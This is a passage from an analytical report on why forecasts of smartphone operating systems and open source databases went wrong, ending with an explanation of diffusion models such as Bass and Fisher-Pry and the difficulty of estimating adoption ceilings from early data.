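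Gartner also underestimated the size of the market. In April 2011 it expected people to buy 1.1 billion smartphones in 2015, and they bought 1.4 billion. The larger market explains only part of the error in its Android forecast, since Android sales were over 600 million higher than expected and total smartphone sales were only about 320 million higher. Android also took sales that Gartner had assigned to Windows and BlackBerry.

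### Convergence on two systems

Phone makers want a system with many apps, and app developers want one with many users. Each group's choice gives the other a reason to follow, so a lead tends to grow. Forecasts that split the market among four or five systems underestimated this effect.

Phone makers had begun to converge on Android by September 2010, when about 20 leading manufacturers and more than 200 mobile operators supported it, according to Informa. IDC's Ramon Llamas said makers liked Android because they could adapt it to their own ideas of a smartphone. Pyramid Research's forecast for Windows Phone relied partly on Samsung, LG and Sony Ericsson continuing to support it. Within a year Sony had pulled out and LG had stopped making Windows phones, according to Ahonen. The Tech Panda (2013) reported that NEC and Panasonic, which had long used other versions of Linux, also moved to Android.

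Developers had similar reasons. In 2013 people bought about 25 Android phones for every Windows phone, so an app for Windows had far fewer potential customers but still cost money to develop and maintain. By 2012 Global Nerdy, written by a former Microsoft employee who had promoted Windows Phone to developers, was advising them to avoid it unless a customer was paying. It put the minimum market share for a viable system at 10%, and Windows never came close to that. Gartner (2015) blamed its flat sales mainly on a "weak ecosystem" of apps and services.

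In September 2010 Gartner analyst Roberta Cozza predicted that the market would "consolidate around a few key OS providers", but a table in the same press release forecast that the combined share of the two largest systems would fall from 67% of sales in 2009 to 60% in 2014. Their actual share in 2014 was 96%. IDC's last three forecasts also wrongly predicted that the combined share of Android and the iPhone would fall, by between 4 and 10 percentage points, when it rose each time.

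The Datamation columnist who reported Gartner's revised 2009 forecast applied this argument to the iPhone. The columnist expected the iPhone to stay well ahead of Android because it had the most apps, and thought the variety of Android phones would confuse buyers. In 2012 Android outsold the iPhone by about 3.5 to 1. The mechanism was real, but an early lead in apps did not show which system would end up with the most users. The iPhone kept enough users to remain attractive to developers.

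In December 2012, Android and the iPhone together had 87% of the smartphone market. BetaNews guessed that there was no room for a third system and that the two would settle at a combined share in the low 90s. IDC forecast that month that they would have 83% in 2016. They had more than 99% that year, so BetaNews made the better forecast.

### The missing entrants

In April 2011 the analyst Horace Dediu criticised these forecasts more generally in Asymco's *The pitfall in platform predictions*. He compared forecasts for 2015 and 2016 by IDC, ABI Research and Ovum, and found that they resembled one another and mostly continued current trends. But most of the change since 2007 had come from two new entrants, the iPhone and Android. Forecasters seemed to assume that the market had become too big for another newcomer, an assumption Dediu likened to calling an organisation "too big to fail". He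 concluded that the future would be very different from the past, and that forecasts assuming otherwise were invalid.

Dediu was right that the forecasts would fail, but new entrants were not the cause. Several arrived or tried to. The Tech Panda listed Sailfish, Tizen and Ubuntu as phone systems due in 2013, The Next Web (2015) named Firefox OS among the small systems still on sale that year, and BlackBerry launched a completely new system. Windows Phone, on sale from late 2010, did best of the recent arrivals, but its share never exceeded 3.2% in Gartner's annual counts.

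The forecasters overestimated newcomers' share. For 2015, IDC's March 2011 table gave "others" 4.6% and Gartner's gave 3.3%, but the actual figure was about 0.3%. By May 2017, Gartner was describing the contest as "clearly between Android and iOS".

Dediu's argument fits the years before 2011 well, and Chrome was a similar unforeseen entrant in browsers. But the argument doesn't help predict when an entrant will appear or how likely one is. Entry was probably easier in 2008, when most people had never owned a smartphone, than in 2013, when smartphones outsold other phones and developers had already written their apps for two systems. A 2011 forecast that left a large share for an unknown newcomer would have been less accurate than one that gave that share to Android.

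### How open Android is

Android's rise was only a partial success for open source. Any company may build phones on Android's open source core, the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), without Google's proprietary services, such as the app store. ABI Research's *Q4 2013 Smartphone OS Results* noted that Google's services were unavailable in China, so makers there shipped phones with AOSP alone, and Google found it harder to earn money from those phones.

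Android's market share depends on whether phones without Google's certification are included. In the last quarter of 2014, makers shipped 206 million Google-certified Android phones, according to ABI Research's *4Q 2014 Smartphone OS Results*. Gartner counted 279 million sales of Android phones of all kinds that quarter, so about a quarter of them may have lacked certification. On these figures, Android had 76% of the market if all phones using its open source code count, and roughly 56% if only those with Google's version do. The second figure is approximate because it combines ABI's shipments with Gartner's sales.

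Gartner's 2010 and 2011 tables covered "open OS" phones. According to a footnote in Gartner (2011), an open OS was one that outside developers could write programs for, whether or not it was open source, so the list included the iPhone and BlackBerry. In a separate forecast in September 2010, Gartner said that open source systems would have more than 60% of the smartphone market in 2014. This was correct, since Android alone had 80.7%, but Gartner was wrong about which system would win because it expected Symbian to supply about half of the open source share.

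Informa said in 2009 that the decision to open Symbian's code was "crucial" to keeping it ahead of Android and Microsoft. The code became public in 2010, but Symbian fell from 37.6% of smartphone sales that year to less than 1% in 2013. In 2011 ABI Research's *Android Overtakes Apple with 44% Worldwide Share of Mobile App Downloads* called Android's open source strategy "the main factor for its success", because a free system had spread to more phones and attracted more app stores. Open source can't be the whole explanation, since Symbian's code was also free and the proprietary iPhone kept its share.

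Symbian is an imperfect test of openness because its code was more than 20 years old by Informa's account and had become hard to update, and Nokia gave up on it a year after the release. Tizen and Firefox OS were open source from the start, but neither gained a noticeable share. Android's free licence probably helped because it came with a modern touchscreen system, a growing supply of apps and Google's money, at a time when most phone makers needed an answer to the iPhone.

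## Database forecasts, 2015 to today

Gartner's best-known database forecast lasted longer than its smartphone forecasts because its analysts kept updating it. In April 2015 Donald Feinberg and Merv Adrian predicted that by 2018 companies would build more than 70% of their new in-house applications on open source databases, and would have converted, or be converting, half of their existing commercial relational databases to open source. Relational databases store information in linked tables and hold most companies' orders, accounts and payrolls. Gartner used "commercial" to mean proprietary products such as Oracle Database and Microsoft's SQL Server. The main open source alternatives were MySQL and PostgreSQL, often called Postgres.

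### A forecast with a moving date

Gartner published the same two percentages at least three times.

| Published | For | New in-house applications | Existing proprietary databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 2018 | More than 70% on an open source database | 50% converted or in process |
| February 2018 | 2022 | More than 70% on an open source database | 50% converted or in process |
| October 2019 | 2022 | More than 70% on an open source database or a cloud service based on one | 50% converted or in process |

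The 2018 forecast implied that the 2015 one had failed, since the analysts would hardly have predicted for 2022 something that had already happened. TechTarget's *Open source DBMS software gains foothold in enterprise IT* pointed out that the date had moved by four years. The forecast levels were supposed to be about four years away in 2018, up from about three in 2015.

The change of wording in *Gartner's State of the Open-Source DBMS Market 2019*, quoted by Days (2019), matters because so many companies now rent databases instead of running them. In a managed service, a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) installs, updates and backs up the database for a fee. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports in *State of Postgres* (2026) that 60% of its customers had Postgres in production in May 2026. About 45% of the Postgres users ran at least one copy themselves. If that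 proportion holds for all of them, excluding managed services would cut Postgres's reach from 60% of Datadog's customers to about 27%.

Gartner had good reason to include managed services, since an application that uses Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL does use PostgreSQL. But some services are only compatible with an open source database. Oracle's HeatWave, for example, accepts the same commands as MySQL but is not open source. The published wording doesn't show whether Gartner would count an application built on HeatWave.

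The conversion claim was vague from the start. EDB's *Open Source is the New Data Center Standard* (2015) quotes the 2015 study twice. One passage gives the forecast as half of the databases "will be converted by 2018" and omits conversions in process, which makes the target much harder to meet. A company that has converted 5 of its 100 databases and plans to convert the rest could count as 5% converted or as 100% in process. Adrian told TechTarget that open source vendors liked to claim they had replaced a rival "as soon as they have one installed instance".

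The meaning of "existing" also changed. In 2015 it covered the databases that companies had then, and in 2018 it presumably also covered those they had bought since. Taken literally, this made the target harder, because databases converted between 2015 and 2018 would no longer count towards the half. Nobody outside Gartner can check this, because the public versions of the forecast give no starting number.

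Companies that sold open source databases did most to spread the forecast. EDB, which sells a version of PostgreSQL, published its article under the name of its marketing chief and ran Days's post on its blog. MariaDB, which sells a close relative of MySQL, offered free copies of the 2018 study in *Report “State of the Open-Source DBMS Market, 2018” by Gartner* (2018). A sponsor can influence a forecast by choosing what the study counts, but these vendors didn't need to, because they could publicise one that suited them.

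The forecast lost some of its detail as it was repeated. *Is your backup ready for the future?*, by the backup software vendor Veritas, changed "new in-house applications" to "new workloads" and added, "Yikes that's NOW!" *How Postgres and Open Source Are Disrupting The Market*, which EDB also put on its website, described a "paradigm shift" with decades of staying power, although the original prediction covered only the next three years.

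### New applications

A company starting a new application has no old data to move or code to rewrite, so open source can compete on price from the first day. In Gartner's 2015 comparison, as EDB reproduced it, three years of Oracle's top edition on one server cost $473,100, and EDB's product cost $41,400. These were list prices, and large customers usually pay less.

Developers have moved towards open source. In a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, the share of respondents using PostgreSQL rose from 36.1% in 2020 to 45.55% in 2023, while SQL Server fell from 33% to 25.45%, according to DevClass (2023). PostgreSQL reached 55.6% in 2025, according to Vonng (2026), a PostgreSQL advocate. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46.5% of respondents wanted to work with PostgreSQL in the next year, compared with 15.2% for SQL Server and 5.2% for Oracle.

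None of this measures the share of new applications. Respondents can name several databases, students and hobbyists answer too, and a developer who used PostgreSQL once counts as much as one who used it for ten projects. A survey of companies has a similar problem. DBTA's *The Future of Oracle Database* reported that 77% of Oracle users had put new applications on other databases in the previous 36 months. This isn't comparable to Gartner's 70%, because a company with 20 new applications counts even if it put 19 of them on Oracle. The other databases also include proprietary ones such as SQL Server, which 59% of respondents used.

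The survey did support Gartner's explanation. Rimini Street (2026), which sponsored it, reported that 58% gave high licence costs as their main reason for putting new applications elsewhere. Rimini Street competes with Oracle to sell support for Oracle databases, so it benefits from complaints about Oracle's prices.

DB-Engines, a website that ranks databases by popularity, has the longest data series. It scores each system using web searches, job advertisements, forum discussions and similar signals, then totals the scores for open source and for proprietary systems. Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World’s Most Popular Databases* (2026) noted that these scores do not measure installations or use.

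| Date | Open source share of DB-Engines popularity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2013 | 36% | Andlinger (2014), in *Open source DBMS's are gaining in popularity* |
| May 2014 | 41% | Andlinger |
| November 2016 | 46% | Gelbmann (2016), in *Exploring the trend towards open source database management systems* |
| January 2021 | 50.1% | Gelbmann (2021), in *Open source database management systems are now more popular than commercial offerings* |
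| January 2026 | low to mid 50s | Linuxiac |

Open source gained about five points in the 16 months before May 2014, then took nearly seven years to gain another nine. Popularity covers old systems as well as new ones, so it should change more slowly than the choice of database for new projects. Even so, it shows no sign of a jump to 70% around 2018 or 2022.

Gartner was therefore right about the direction, and its 70% forecast may have come true for some kinds of company, but there is no adequate measure to check it against. That would require a representative sample of new in-house applications and the database each one uses.

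Counting databases is getting harder because AI agents now create them too. Datadog found that AI coding assistants overwhelmingly choose Postgres when they set up a new application. According to data from Databricks, which sells a Postgres service, the database ran for less than 10 seconds in about half of the applications built by agents (Foley, *AWS, Microsoft, Oracle, and Google Cloud Lead the Database Market*). A count that included these databases would probably favour open source heavily, but it would reveal little about where companies keep their important data.

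### Converting old databases

Converting an existing database saves less money than choosing EDB's product for a new application, and it costs more. An Oracle customer has already bought its licences, so leaving saves only the annual support fee, which Gartner's three-year total implies was $62,700 a server. Over three years that comes to $188,100, or $146,700 after paying $41,400 for EDB's product. Choosing EDB over Oracle for a new application saves $431,700, almost three times as much. The freed Oracle licences still have value if the company needs them elsewhere, as EDB recommended.

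That smaller saving has to cover the cost of the conversion. Each brand of database has its own dialect of SQL, the language for querying tables, and many companies keep part of their business logic in stored procedures, which are programs that run inside the database. Engineers have to rewrite this code for the new system, move the data and retrain the staff who look after the database. They also have to test every application that uses it, because a mistake can stop orders or payments.

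Food Logistics' *Only 6% of Challenging Database Migrations Completed on Time* reported on a survey by Caylent, a consultancy that sells help with database migrations and moves to AWS. Only 6% of respondents said their organisation had finished its hardest migration on time, and 46% reported at least five hours of downtime. Moving the data, testing the new database and converting its structure took the most time. The survey covered every kind of migration, including upgrades to a newer version of the same product, so its results don't isolate the difficulty of switching to open source.

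Gartner's forecast left little time for such work. Converting half of all proprietary databases between April 2015 and the end of 2018 would have meant converting an average of more than 1.1% of them every month. For a bank with 1,000 databases, that is 11 a month for almost four years. Some companies moved quickly. MariaDB reported that DBS Bank in Singapore had moved more than half of its mission-critical applications to MariaDB's software in two years. But vendors choose their best customers for press releases, so DBS may not be typical.

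Surveys of Oracle users suggest that conversion on this scale was unusual. In a Rimini Street survey published by ANSA (2021), one year before Gartner's revised date, 35% of respondents were considering or moving to open source databases where possible. Even if all of them had converted every database, and all the companies were the same size, the total would have been 15 points short of half.

Later plans were more ambitious. Freeman's *Oracle Database Market Update*, another account of Rimini Street's research, reported that 80% of Oracle customers planned to move some or all of their databases to alternatives within one to three years. "Some" could mean a single database, and the most popular destinations, AWS and Microsoft's Azure, sell proprietary databases as well as open source ones. DBTA's *Tracking the Diversification and Decentralization Revolution in Databases* reported on a 2025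 survey of 218 data managers at companies that use Oracle. Most were keeping their existing databases and adding others for new needs, and 40% also used PostgreSQL.

eWeek's *Open-Source Databases MySQL, PostgreSQL, Adoption Rising* had already reported that companies used open source to avoid buying licences for new projects but were in no hurry to replace existing systems, partly because of the cost and work of migration.

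Oracle's accounts also show no mass departure of database customers. Oracle reported that its software revenue fell 1%, to $24.5 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. That total includes business applications as well as databases, and higher prices may have hidden some losses. But if customers had replaced half of their Oracle databases by 2022, support fees would probably have fallen much further.

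The claim about conversion was almost certainly wrong for 2018 and probably wrong for 2022, at least if "in process" means that work has begun. Measuring the size of the error would require tracking what became of a sample of proprietary databases from 2015, and nobody seems to have published such a study. Cloud providers could supply some of the data, but Vonng notes that none of them publishes its number of databases by type.

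AI may make conversion cheaper, because language models are good at translating stored procedures from one dialect to another, but the converted code still needs testing. Even Microsoft, which wants Oracle's customers to move to PostgreSQL on Azure, tells its partners that AI-assisted conversion requires independent validation.

### Sales of proprietary databases sped up

In its 2015 study, Gartner also predicted that open source databases would take work that would otherwise have gone to commercial products, leading to "declining growth rates for the latter". Asay argued in *Open source threatens to eat the database market* that this was already happening. In 2014, revenue from open source databases grew 31% to $562 million, while the market as a whole grew 5.4%.

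The market then grew much faster. Revenue rose 18.4% in 2018 to $46 billion, according to Gartner (2019). *DBMS Market Transformation 2021* (2022), on Adrian's blog IT Market Strategy, put growth at 19% in 2020 and 22.3% in 2021, when revenue was almost $80 billion. Revenue rose 13.4% in 2024 to $119.5 billion, according to Fintech News Switzerland, which also reported a Gartner forecast of $161 billion for 2026.

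These totals include open source products, so they don't settle the question alone. But Microsoft, whose main database is proprietary, increased its database revenue by 20.9% in 2021, about four times the growth rate of the whole market in 2014. Cloud services supplied 68% of the market's growth in 2018. The remaining growth, about 5.9 percentage points, came from software that customers ran themselves, and was slightly more than the whole market's growth in 2014.

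Spending on databases that customers ran themselves kept rising. It grew by $3.2 billion in 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *On-premises Database Market Still Relevant Despite Cloud Dominance* (2022), which is about 9% when measured against Adrian's figures. Gartner explained that most of the growth in 2018 had come from price increases and upgrades that customers felt forced to make, and little from new installations. Revenue from older products could therefore rise even if their use did not.

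The prediction was more accurate for particular companies. Oracle fell to third place in 2021 because its cloud revenue grew more slowly than the market, and IBM dropped from second in 2013 to fifth. Gartner forecast declining growth, but growth rose. Without open source, sales of proprietary databases might have grown even faster, though that can't be measured.

Adrian's other revenue forecast seems to have come true. In 2018 he told TechTarget that open source would account for more than 10% of spending on database software by 2019. Percona's *The State of the Open Source Database Industry in 2020* estimated spending on open source databases at $7 billion to $8 billion a year, including cloud services. By Adrian's figures the whole market was about $55 billion in 2019 and $65 billion in 2020, so open source's share was between 11% and 15%. Percona sells support for open source databases,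 and its estimate is partly guesswork because most vendors don't publish the figure.

### Cloud companies earned most of the money

Cloud providers sell both open source and commercial databases, which the forecast treated as rivals. When a company rents PostgreSQL from Amazon, its application counts towards Gartner's 70% and its payments count towards the growth of the commercial market. The price of a managed service also covers computers, storage and administration, which a software licence does not, so renting a database can add more to measured database revenue than buying the licence did, even if the customer stores the same data.

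By early 2018 Gartner estimated that AWS was the leading vendor of open source databases, though AWS had created none of the main ones. In 2021 AWS and Microsoft each had about $17.5 billion of database revenue, a figure calculated from the gap Adrian reported between them. According to IT Market Strategy, the 13 sizeable independent companies that mainly sold products based on open source together had at least $3.1 billion, or 3.9% of the market, and Cloudera and MongoDB accounted for more than half of that.

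Adrian thought that cloud companies' revenue from open source databases "may well exceed" that of all the independents combined, but the providers don't report it separately. Adrian (2018), in *Open*, reports that an earlier study by Feinberg and Adrian put open source at 7.6% of database revenue. That figure covered all offerings based on open source, so the fall to 3.9% reflects a narrower count, not a decline.

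Nonrelational databases show the same concentration. They brought in $14.8 billion in 2021, of which AWS had $6.4 billion and eight specialist companies $2.3 billion, according to IT Market Strategy. Part of AWS's total came from proprietary databases such as DynamoDB. The order at the top has since been stable, and Foley reports that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google have held the first four places for four years.

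Gartner also expected databases to move to the cloud sooner than they did. In 2019 it forecast that companies would have deployed or moved 75% of all databases to a cloud platform by 2022. Cloud services had 49% of database revenue in 2021 and 64% of a $119.7 billion market a few years later, according to TechTarget's *AWS Named a Cloud Database Leader* (2026). Those are shares of revenue, whereas Gartner forecast the share of databases. The companies in the 2025 Oracle survey had only 37% of their databases on cloud infrastructure.

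### Vendors change their licences

Open source licences allow cloud providers to sell other people's software as a service, and the companies that had written much of it objected. In October 2018 MongoDB replaced its open source licence with the Server Side Public License, which it wrote itself. Stratechery's *AWS, MongoDB, and the Economic Realities of Open Source* explains that anyone who sells MongoDB as a service under this licence must publish the code of their entire supporting system, not just their changes to MongoDB, which a cloud provider is unlikely to agree to. The Open Source Initiative does not accept the licence as open source because the licence discriminates against one field of use.

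Amazon got around MongoDB's new licence in January 2019 by launching DocumentDB, which accepts MongoDB's commands without using the newly licensed code. MongoDB's own cloud service, Atlas, still grew. Percona reported that Atlas revenue rose by more than 185% in one quarter and went from 21% to 40% of MongoDB's revenue in a year. Customers may have preferred MongoDB's own product to Amazon's, so the growth can't be credited entirely to the licence.

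Elastic restricted the licence of its search database, Elasticsearch, in 2021, and AWS responded by continuing the last open version under the name OpenSearch. Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, restricted its licence in March 2024. EDB's *PostgreSQL's incredible trip to the top with developers* notes that within days, developers backed by AWS, Google and others had started Valkey, a copy that keeps the older, permissive licence. Elastic and Redis have since added an open source licence again. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 23.5% of respondents wanted to use Redis and 4.9% wanted to use Valkey.

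PostgreSQL has avoided these disputes so far. Its contributors work for many competing companies, none of which can change the licence alone.

The licence changes make Gartner's forecast even harder to judge. Adrian's 2021 count of open source vendors included MongoDB, although he described its free edition as "source-available". DB-Engines' *Popularity of open source DBMS versus commercial DBMS* (2025) still classed MongoDB as open source in June 2025. That month, the five most popular open source systems and the five most popular proprietary ones had a combined popularity score of 4,722, and open source had 49% of it. If MongoDB counts as proprietary, the open source share of those ten systems drops to 40%.

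The Stack Overflow survey's figures for the databases developers want to use change in the same way. About 77% of the databases respondents wanted to use were open source or had once been. Excluding MongoDB lowers the share to about 71%, and excluding CockroachDB too, which also gave up its open source licence, lowers it to just below 70%.

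## How diffusion models work and why early data mislead them

Most of the forecasts described so far came from analysts' judgement or from extending a trend, either in a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. Extended trends eventually pass 100%, as the projections for Chrome and Android did. Diffusion models avoid this because they include a ceiling, the level at which adoption stops growing. They also derive the shape of the curve from an assumption about why people adopt a product, so a reader can question the assumption as well as the result.

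### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known diffusion model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). (The title is a misprint of "A New Product Growth Model for Consumer Durables".) Bass assumed that some people buy a new product regardless of what others do, perhaps because of an advertisement, while others buy it because they know or see people who already have it.

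Let F be the fraction of all eventual adopters who have adopted so far. It starts at 0 and approaches 1, and F = 1 means that the product has reached its ceiling, even if most people never wanted it. For someone who will adopt but has not done so yet, the chance of adopting now, expressed as a yearly rate, is

p + qF

The coefficient p measures independent adoption and stays the same throughout. The coefficient q measures imitation, and it counts for more as F grows. Since a fraction 1 − F of the eventual adopters are still to come, the speed of adoption is

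dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Adoption is slow at first because there are few people to imitate, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. Moving everything that contains F to one side and integrating from F = 0 at launch gives

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p × e^((p+q)t)

Solving this for F gives the closed form, which produces the familiar S-shaped curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

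The time of peak adoption follows from the same equations. The speed (p + qF)(1 − F) is greatest when F = (q − p) / 2q. At that point (p + qF) / (1 − F) equals q, so q = p × e^((p+q)t), and the peak comes at

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and then fall. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

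Typical values for past products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which put the peak at ln(12.67) / 0.41, or about 6.2 years. The table shows how the two forces change over time.

| Years after launch | Eventual adopters who have adopted | Yearly chance that a remaining one adopts | New adopters per year, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 16% | 10.4% |
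| 6.2 (peak) | 46% | 21% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 34% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 40% | 1.1% |

The result depends heavily on the value of p. *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion* (El Zarwi, Vij and Walker, 2017) illustrates the model with p = 0.005 and q = 0.3. With those values, only about 6% of eventual adopters have adopted after five years, and new adoptions peak after more than 13 years.

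Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the same pattern in many other products, services and countries. But most of these tests used historical data, where p, q and the ceiling can be chosen to match the whole curve. A forecaster has to estimate them from the beginning of the curve.

### Substitution and competition

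Bass's equation describes one new product spreading through its market. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, modelled a new technology replacing an old one. If s is the new technology's share of the market, the model says that s grows in proportion to the share the old technology still holds:

ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

The ratio of new share to old share, s / (1 − s), then grows by a constant percentage, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

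ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + kt

Fisher and Pry found that this equation fitted data on a wide variety of past substitutions "remarkably well". It has the same form as Bass's with p = 0 and is easy to use, because two observations are enough to draw the line. It also assumes the new technology will eventually take the whole market.

That assumption would have produced forecasts for Android that were too high. Android's share of smartphone sales rose from 9.6% in the first quarter of 2010 to 36.0% a year later, so the ratio of its share to everyone else's rose from 0.11 to 0.56. If the ratio had kept growing at that rate, Android would have had about 85% of sales in 2012 and more than 99% in 2015. Its actual shares were 66.4% and 81.6%. The 2012 forecast is about 18 percentage points too high, three times the error of a straight line through the same two observations. The model assumes that a new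 technology replaces a single old one, but Android's rivals included the iPhone, which was growing too.

The Lotka–Volterra equations drop the assumption that the newcomer must win. Biologists developed them for species that compete for the same food, and economists later applied them to products. If two competitors have A and B users, the textbook form given by Simulistics, a maker of modelling software, can be written as

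dA/dt = r1 × A × (1 − b1 × A − c1 × B)

dB/dt = r2 × B × (1 − b2 × B − c2 × A)

The coefficients r1 and r2 are the products' growth rates when both are very small. The b terms measure how much each product's own size slows its growth, and the c terms measure how much its rival's size slows it.

Suppose each product would reach 100 million users on its own, so b = 0.01 for both when users are counted in millions. If each of the rival's users slows a product's growth half as much as one of its own users does (c = 0.005), the two products settle at about 67 million users each. If each of the rival's users slows it twice as much (c = 0.02) and the growth rates are equal, whichever product is ahead drives out the other. The smartphone market looked more like the second case, since phone makers and app developers kept abandoning the smaller systems.

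Fisher and Pry's equations are the special case in which a larger market slows both products equally. The b and c terms then cancel, and the ratio of A to B grows at the constant rate r1 − r2. *Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations and the mechanism of technological substitution* (1989) showed that several other substitution models can be derived in a similar way.

The more realistic equations need more data. A model of two competitors has six coefficients, and a model of five has 30. Gartner's 2010 smartphone forecast covered five named systems, one of which had been on sale for less than two years. Escobido points out in *A dynamic model of competition* that the coefficients are usually held constant. No constant coefficient could have described Symbian's competition with Android both before and after Nokia announced it was giving up on Symbian.

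### Why the ceiling is invisible at first

Every one of these models needs a ceiling, whether the forecaster estimates it or, like Fisher and Pry, assumes it. Early data say very little about where it is. Take two invented products that each start with 1% of a market and follow a logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how close the product is to its ceiling:

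dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

One product has a ceiling K of 20% and a growth rate r of 0.45 a year. The other has a ceiling of 60% and a growth rate of 0.40.

| Year | Ceiling 20%, rate 0.45 | Ceiling 60%, rate 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 28.8% |
| 15 | 19.6% | 52.3% |

In the first five years, the two yearly figures never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, although one ceiling is three times the other. This is because the term 1 − N/K has little effect while market share is small. When a product has 2% of the market, a ceiling of 20% slows its growth by a tenth and a ceiling of 60% slows it by a thirtieth, and a slightly higher growth rate in the curve with the lower ceiling offsets that difference.

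With perfect data, a forecaster could still tell the products apart in year 5, because the low-ceiling product's growth slowed from 52% in its first year to 38% in its fifth, while the other's slowed only from 48% to 44%. Real counts are far too inaccurate for this. StatCounter corrected its June 2026 figure for desktop Linux by 1.2 points, six times the largest gap between these curves. An error of a tenth of a point in the year 4 figure would change the fifth year's growth by about three percentage points.

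A forecaster who picks the wrong curve in year 5, mistaking a 60% ceiling for a 20% one or the reverse, will be about 12 points off in year 10. That is far better than assuming no change if the true ceiling is 60%, when assuming no change would miss by 22 points, but worse if the true ceiling is 20%, when it would miss by 10.

Evidence of the ceiling appears when yearly gains start to shrink, which on a logistic curve happens at half the ceiling. The first product reaches that point after about six and a half years and the second after about ten. Until then, the same numbers can fit both a forecast that growth will stop soon and a forecast that it has hardly begun.

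### Bias in estimates from short series

Errors in the Bass model's estimated ceiling seem to run mostly in one direction, so they matter more than if they were as often too high as too low. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien studied what happens when researchers estimate p, q and the ceiling together from adoption data. They used nonlinear least squares, a standard method that searches for the three values whose curve lies closest to the observations.

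One study fitted the model to data on twelve innovations and refitted it as later observations were added. On average, when observed adoption was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher, q was about 10% lower and p was about 15% higher. If the estimated ceiling were 20 million when 10 million people had adopted a product, this pattern would raise it to about 28 million by the time 20 million had adopted. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of existing adopters, so the fitted curve made growth look nearly over.

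Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the Bass model, with coefficients they had chosen, to find out whether the products or the method caused the drift. The estimates drifted by about the same amount, even though the model was exactly right. In conditions typical of marketing data, the method can put the ceiling 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. For example, it could put a true ceiling of 50% of households at 40%. The size of the bias depended on how noisy the data were, how many observations there were and how far adoption was from the ceiling.

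They traced the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of coefficients. As with the invented products above, a low ceiling with fast growth fits the early years about as well as a high ceiling with slower growth, so small errors in the data can push the estimate from one to the other. This also explains why estimates of q fall as estimates of the ceiling rise.

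A more flexible model does not solve this. For six innovations, adding coefficients to allow for other influences made the estimates change more as data accumulated. Some of the drift in real data may have other causes, such as a growing population, which raises the true ceiling. Van den Bulte and Lilien still judged the problems large enough to make long-term forecasting with such models "problematic".

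A later paper, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the coefficients can also drift the opposite way, depending on the curve's skew, meaning whether adoption rises faster or more slowly than it tails off. Forecasters therefore can't correct a Bass estimate by routinely adding 25% to the ceiling.

Temporary stalls in early sales also make forecasting harder. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) reviews research on "saddles", in which sales reach an early peak, drop for a while and later exceed that peak. Linux server sales followed a similar pattern, stalling between 1999 and 2002 without dropping much, then growing quickly again. A Bass curve fitted in 2002 would probably have peaked at the pause and put the ceiling far too low.

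Data from before sales take off are even less informative. Golder and Tellis, whose work Peres and colleagues summarise, studied 31 successful product categories in the United States. Those introduced after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off, and by then only 1.7% of potential buyers had bought one. A product can spend years with a tiny, flat share, as desktop Linux did, whether or not it eventually takes off. Golder and Tellis's averages don't help distinguish the two cases because they include only successes.

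### Borrowing from past products

A new product's own data are so uninformative that forecasters often borrow coefficients from older products that seem similar. Lilien and colleagues recommend setting the ceiling separately, such as with a survey of what people intend to buy, and using sales data only to estimate p and q. This avoids estimating the ceiling from early sales, which are least informative about it, but the forecast is then only as good as the survey. The GVU survey of web users, for example, gave far too optimistic a picture of Netscape.

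The forecast also depends heavily on which past product is used as an analogy. Past values of p typically lie between 0.01 and 0.03, and those of q between 0.3 and 0.5. At the low end of both ranges, new adoptions peak after 11 years, and 11% of eventual adopters have adopted by year five. At the high end, new adoptions peak after 5.3 years, and 43% have adopted by year five. A forecaster who picks typical values can therefore be wrong about year-five adoption by a factor of four.

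Analogies also tend to make forecasts too optimistic. Lilien and colleagues warn of a "success bias", because published sales histories mostly describe products that succeeded. A forecaster who compares desktop Linux with colour television assumes that desktop Linux will succeed and estimates only how long it will take. Lilien and colleagues suggest including the probability of failure, though they note that little is known about the sales patterns of products that failed.

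Two lines of research have tried to make borrowing more systematic. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 sets of estimates from 15 articles and used a Bayesian method to combine them with data on a new product. Such a forecast starts near the average of past products and moves towards the new product's own figures as they accumulate. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, added the time between a product's development and its launch, which forecasters know before the first sale. Products with a longer wait had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales, and including the wait significantly improved early forecasts.

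Forecasts made before launch can also change what happens. *The Bass Model In Action* reports that the US Department of Energy applied the Bass model to solar batteries in 1980, basing p and q partly on a survey of home builders. The results suggested that the technology was not yet good enough for its users to recommend it, so the department postponed the planned large-scale launch. The forecast can't be checked against actual sales because the launch it described did not take place.

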